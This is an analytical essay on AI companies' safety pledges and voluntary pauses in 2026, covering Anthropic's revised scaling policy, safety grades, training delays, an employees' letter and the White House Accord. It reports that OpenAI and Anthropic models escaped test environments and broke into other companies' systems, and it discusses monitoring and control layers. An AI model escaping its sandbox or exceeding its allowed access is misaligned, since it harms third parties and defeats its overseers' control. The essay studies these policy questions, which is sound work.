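Anthropic's promise to wait depends on the size of its lead, as caution does in *Racing to the Precipice*. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race with a careless rival, when the danger may be greatest.

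In its defence, Anthropic (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that governments have been slow to act, that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that one company can't carry out some of the strongest security measures alone. It is keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its board must approve any report that relies heavily on the risks posed by rivals to justify going ahead.

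The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, wrote a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter on it recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that years earlier he had written about exceptions in case rivals were careless.

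The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But both versions kept strict safeguards as the default, which Anthropic could relax in these cases, while the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals do the same or Anthropic is well ahead.

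Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They add that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

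In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a policy without firm limits makes it easier to accept slightly more risk each time.

Outsiders will find these provisions hard to police, because a first mover and a follower can each cite the other as a reason to hurry. OpenAI does have to announce an adjustment and publish evidence for it, and Anthropic has to explain how comparisons with rivals affected its decisions. Both policies also allow a company to do better than it promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

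## Safety practice and voluntary pauses among AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's pause in November was one of several in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training that summer, and both delayed releases. Developers further behind don't seem to have done anything similar. This looks like evidence against the popular claim that first movers are more reckless, since the leading companies slowed down. But they may have had reasons other than caution, and some of the pauses covered less than they seemed to.

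### Safety grades and position in the race

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control. The institute published the grades in July but stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they do not reflect the pauses.

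The table shows the grades alongside each company's position in late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models. Those three were too close for ranking them against each other to mean much.

| Company | Position in capability | Safety grade (rank out of nine) | Full safety framework published? | Safety pause in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading group | C+ (1st) | Yes | Yes |
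| OpenAI | Leading group | C (2nd) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Leading group | C (3rd) | Yes | None known |
| Meta | Behind | Above F (4th) | Yes | None known |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (China) | Behind | Above F (5th and 6th) | No | None known |
| xAI | Behind | F (7th) | Yes | None known |
| DeepSeek (China) | Behind | F (8th) | No | None known |
| Mistral (France) | Behind | F (9th) | No | None known |

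The underlying scores, out of 4, vary widely. Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The three leading developers have the three best grades. If grades were unrelated to capability, this would happen by chance one time in 84, so the two are probably connected. But nine companies are too few to show why. A lead might make it easier for a company to be cautious, or investors' money might pay for both better models and larger safety teams. The index also relies on published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a careful company that disclosed little would get a poor grade. Anthropic gets some of its credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models.

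The nine companies also aren't independent cases. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the reviewers attribute the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. Grades can change quickly. In an earlier edition, Meta ranked sixth and xAI fourth.

No company scored above C− for existential safety. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and the reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. However, two of those four companies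 had paused within weeks of the report.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July some of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then stopped running its strongest models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and later restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, though smaller ones continued.

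On 7 August, OpenAI gained a second reason to slow down when it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. It delayed the release, then launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic's summer pause became public about two weeks after OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

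The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because it did not follow an accident. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision.

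| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Release of Astra | Possible critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | To improve monitoring and seal off its research systems |
| About 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Incidents during testing |
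| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | To improve safety |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To secure the weights and improve alignment |

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from pausing. It also estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about 20% more of that work with the same chips.

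The pauses are hard to verify. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started pretraining, and a company whose chips or data arrived late could describe its delay the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that ad hoc slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable ones. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

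In September, OpenAI talked about slowing down more than it visibly slowed down. Sam Altman told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also said putting safety first would have drawbacks but would be worth it. He told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. On 29 September he said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the same day OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

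*The New York Times* also reported that day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the summer pause partly corrected earlier carelessness. A company that pauses in August may have been reckless in spring, and a record of its pauses would not show that.

### Delays with other causes

Well-known delays at the other large American developers had more ordinary causes. *The Information* reported in December 2023 that Google had postponed launch events for its Gemini model because it didn't handle some non-English questions reliably. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had put off its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024 and released it the following February, without presenting the wait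 as a safety measure. These companies were willing to miss a date when the product wasn't good enough to sell. We can infer little from this about how they would treat a model that worked well but looked dangerous.

The US government can also slow a release. According to Newsday, an executive order in June 2026 let officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before launch, if the developer agreed. OpenAI's delay of Astra lasted about as long, but it appears to have been the company's own decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

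Other cases may be harder to classify because the rules for this vetting are confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked President Trump on 9 September to publish them. Until the rules are public, outsiders may not know whether a developer that waits a month before a launch is holding back voluntarily or waiting for a federal review.

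### Using a model before releasing it

A company that delays a public release may already have deployed the model internally. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra while the release was on hold. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including during training.

AI companies can benefit from using their own models internally. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later it revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved a result that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A company with a model like that can use it to build the next one while the public and most of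 its rivals have nothing comparable.

Holding back a release can lengthen a company's lead. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. If it kept such a model from the public for three months after finishing it, it would still have about 11 weeks to use the model to speed up its own research while no customer or competitor could use it.

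Delaying a model's release keeps criminals from misusing it in the meantime and gives the developer more time to find faults while only its own staff are using it. But a delay gives much less protection from a model that does harm without being told to. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, and the companies whose systems the models entered were not given a choice. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company, which implies that OpenAI had been assessing them afterwards.

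Delaying training is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying a release, because a company can use a trained model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's suspended training run are therefore stronger evidence than Astra's 27-day launch delay. Internal use also makes the first mover hard to identify, because outsiders would call a company a follower if it were the first to use a new kind of AI but the last to sell it.

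### Why the leaders slowed down

A lead may give a company room to be careful, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, which would explain why the companies further back didn't pause. But the size of the lead can't be the whole explanation, because the leaders were close together. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a delay that long, a company three months ahead would lose half its lead, and a company that was level would fall behind. Two companies that pause in the same summer, though, lose little ground to each other.

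Leaders also encounter new hazards first. OpenAI paused after its models had broken into other companies' systems and a new model looked capable of serious cyberattacks. A developer with weaker models might never have faced that decision. This explanation fits the timing of the August pauses best. It also means leaders may be no more cautious by nature than followers, who could also pause when their models become as capable.

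Meta offers a partial test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own in early August, but at the start of September Nolan still counted Anthropic as only the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause. Meta apparently carried on after a similar warning. Its incident may have been less serious, or it may have paused without telling anyone, so I wouldn't put much weight on one comparison.

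A more cynical explanation is that leaders want rules that slow their rivals. Gizmodo reported that both companies called for an international AI watchdog in June. A company that already has audits and secure computing can meet requirements for them more easily than a newcomer can. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for safety might be worth money in a share sale.

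A wish to burden competitors doesn't explain some of Anthropic's positions well. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm. A company with only that motive would have little reason to ask for either. It also wouldn't need to delay its own training, unless it thought doing so would make its proposals more persuasive. Voting records and lobbying expenses on particular bills would be better evidence of motive than essays.

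Computing power was also short. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. A company in that position loses less by delaying training, since it can use the chips to serve paying customers. The shortage may therefore have made restraint less expensive in September, but it doesn't explain the summer pause. Altman was already describing a pause in July, before Astra's launch created this demand, and a company trying to save computing power would hardly have added 20% to some of its costs for monitoring. To judge Anthropic's November delay in the same way, we would need to know how the company used its chips during the six weeks.

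Employees probably mattered too. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, saying of it and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The same week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow down alone. Such statements show that people at both companies knew of the danger, so nobody will be able to call it an honest mistake if the companies keep racing.

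### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei has an older argument for why a careful company should compete at the front, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods so that others can use them. Its good practices attract talented people, and rivals that lose recruits copy the practices to compete. Its published risk analyses help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

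He thinks a company has more influence when it leads, and he is explicit that this doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A strong new model from Anthropic gives its competitors a reason to hurry, whatever they learn from its safety work.

Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic have built similar systems for spotting dangerous behaviour during training, and both asked METR to review their incidents. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei says the White House later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But OpenAI was the first of the two to announce a training pause that summer, so the good example doesn't have to come from Anthropic or from the leading company.

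Bad examples can spread in the same way. Four leading companies, including Anthropic, weakened their promises to pause, some of them citing what competitors might do. This race to the bottom happened while Anthropic was at or near the front and had the best safety grade.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most direct objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and drawing other companies into both. This does more harm than good if, as he believes, even the best current safety practice is far too weak. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can lead on safety from second place, though Amodei says the effect is weaker.

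As a rough illustration, suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 27%. A more careful fourth developer then joins them, with a 5% chance of its own. If its example reduces each rival's chance to 8%, the combined chance falls slightly, to 26%. But if the extra competition pushes each rival back up to 9%, the combined chance rises to 28%. In that case the newcomer has increased the overall risk, even though it is the most careful of the four and has made its rivals more careful.

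So Amodei can be right about recruits and rivals but wrong about the overall effect. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors or how much safer it makes them. He now asks for laws as well, which suggests he thinks setting an example isn't enough.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

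The letter doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises this choice, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary now can still agree that it should be possible. The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day, including those of Amodei and Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed it. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that the signers made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. We can't infer from these shares how many of the others disagreed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Meta was well represented, but xAI was absent.

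Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that if experts were arguing about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately. Other critics feared that any mechanism for slowing AI down would lead to international tyranny.

The summer's training pauses probably weren't a success for the letter, at least at OpenAI, although a well-known employee there who posts as Roon wondered whether they were. By the day after the letter appeared, Altman had said that the company had partly stopped training because of its security incident.

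Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down but each loses by slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, a company would race even if it knew that its rivals would slow down. The letter is also consistent with a more hopeful situation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company would slow down if it could be sure that the others would too. Inspections that prove rivals have slowed down could be enough for companies that only need reassurance, but companies in a true prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties.

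Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned that an agreement between competitors to slow down raises antitrust problems. That is a reason to involve the government even if every company is willing.

After the letter, companies had the same incentive to move fast. A company that ignored it lost nothing except perhaps the goodwill of some employees, and the tools requested in it would take time to build. Its main effect may have been to make it easier for executives to propose a slowdown without seeming to admit weakness, since the chief scientists of rival companies had signed the same statement.

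### The White House Accord

Two months later, on 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it.) According to Mascellino, the Accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

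1. Systems that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those systems work and whether anyone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

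The Accord creates no new regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Even so, the Accord goes beyond what some of its signatories had been doing. In July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a real internal checking team there would be a large change. Auditors who report to a board committee would also leave a record of what directors knew, which could matter if a court later had to decide whether a company had been reckless.

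But the Accord hardly affects the reward for being first. It doesn't limit speed, and companies face no penalty for breaking the agreement. A signatory that skips the monitoring can still use the savings to get ahead, and the public may never find out, because auditors report to the board under the Accord. The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, which might eventually make such cheating easier to notice. No Chinese company signed. Three weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

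Stronger proposals would limit speed directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a given level of capability. If no company may pass that level before a certain date, a company gains nothing by getting there early and might as well spend the time on testing. Amodei's outline for a law includes a similar measure, along with a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. It also includes risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, which discourage haste but don't remove the reward for finishing first.

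On 30 November, the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also praised commercial competition for driving progress. Until governments act on such proposals, each company decides for itself whether to show restraint. In Gan's model of three companies, restraint by one achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.
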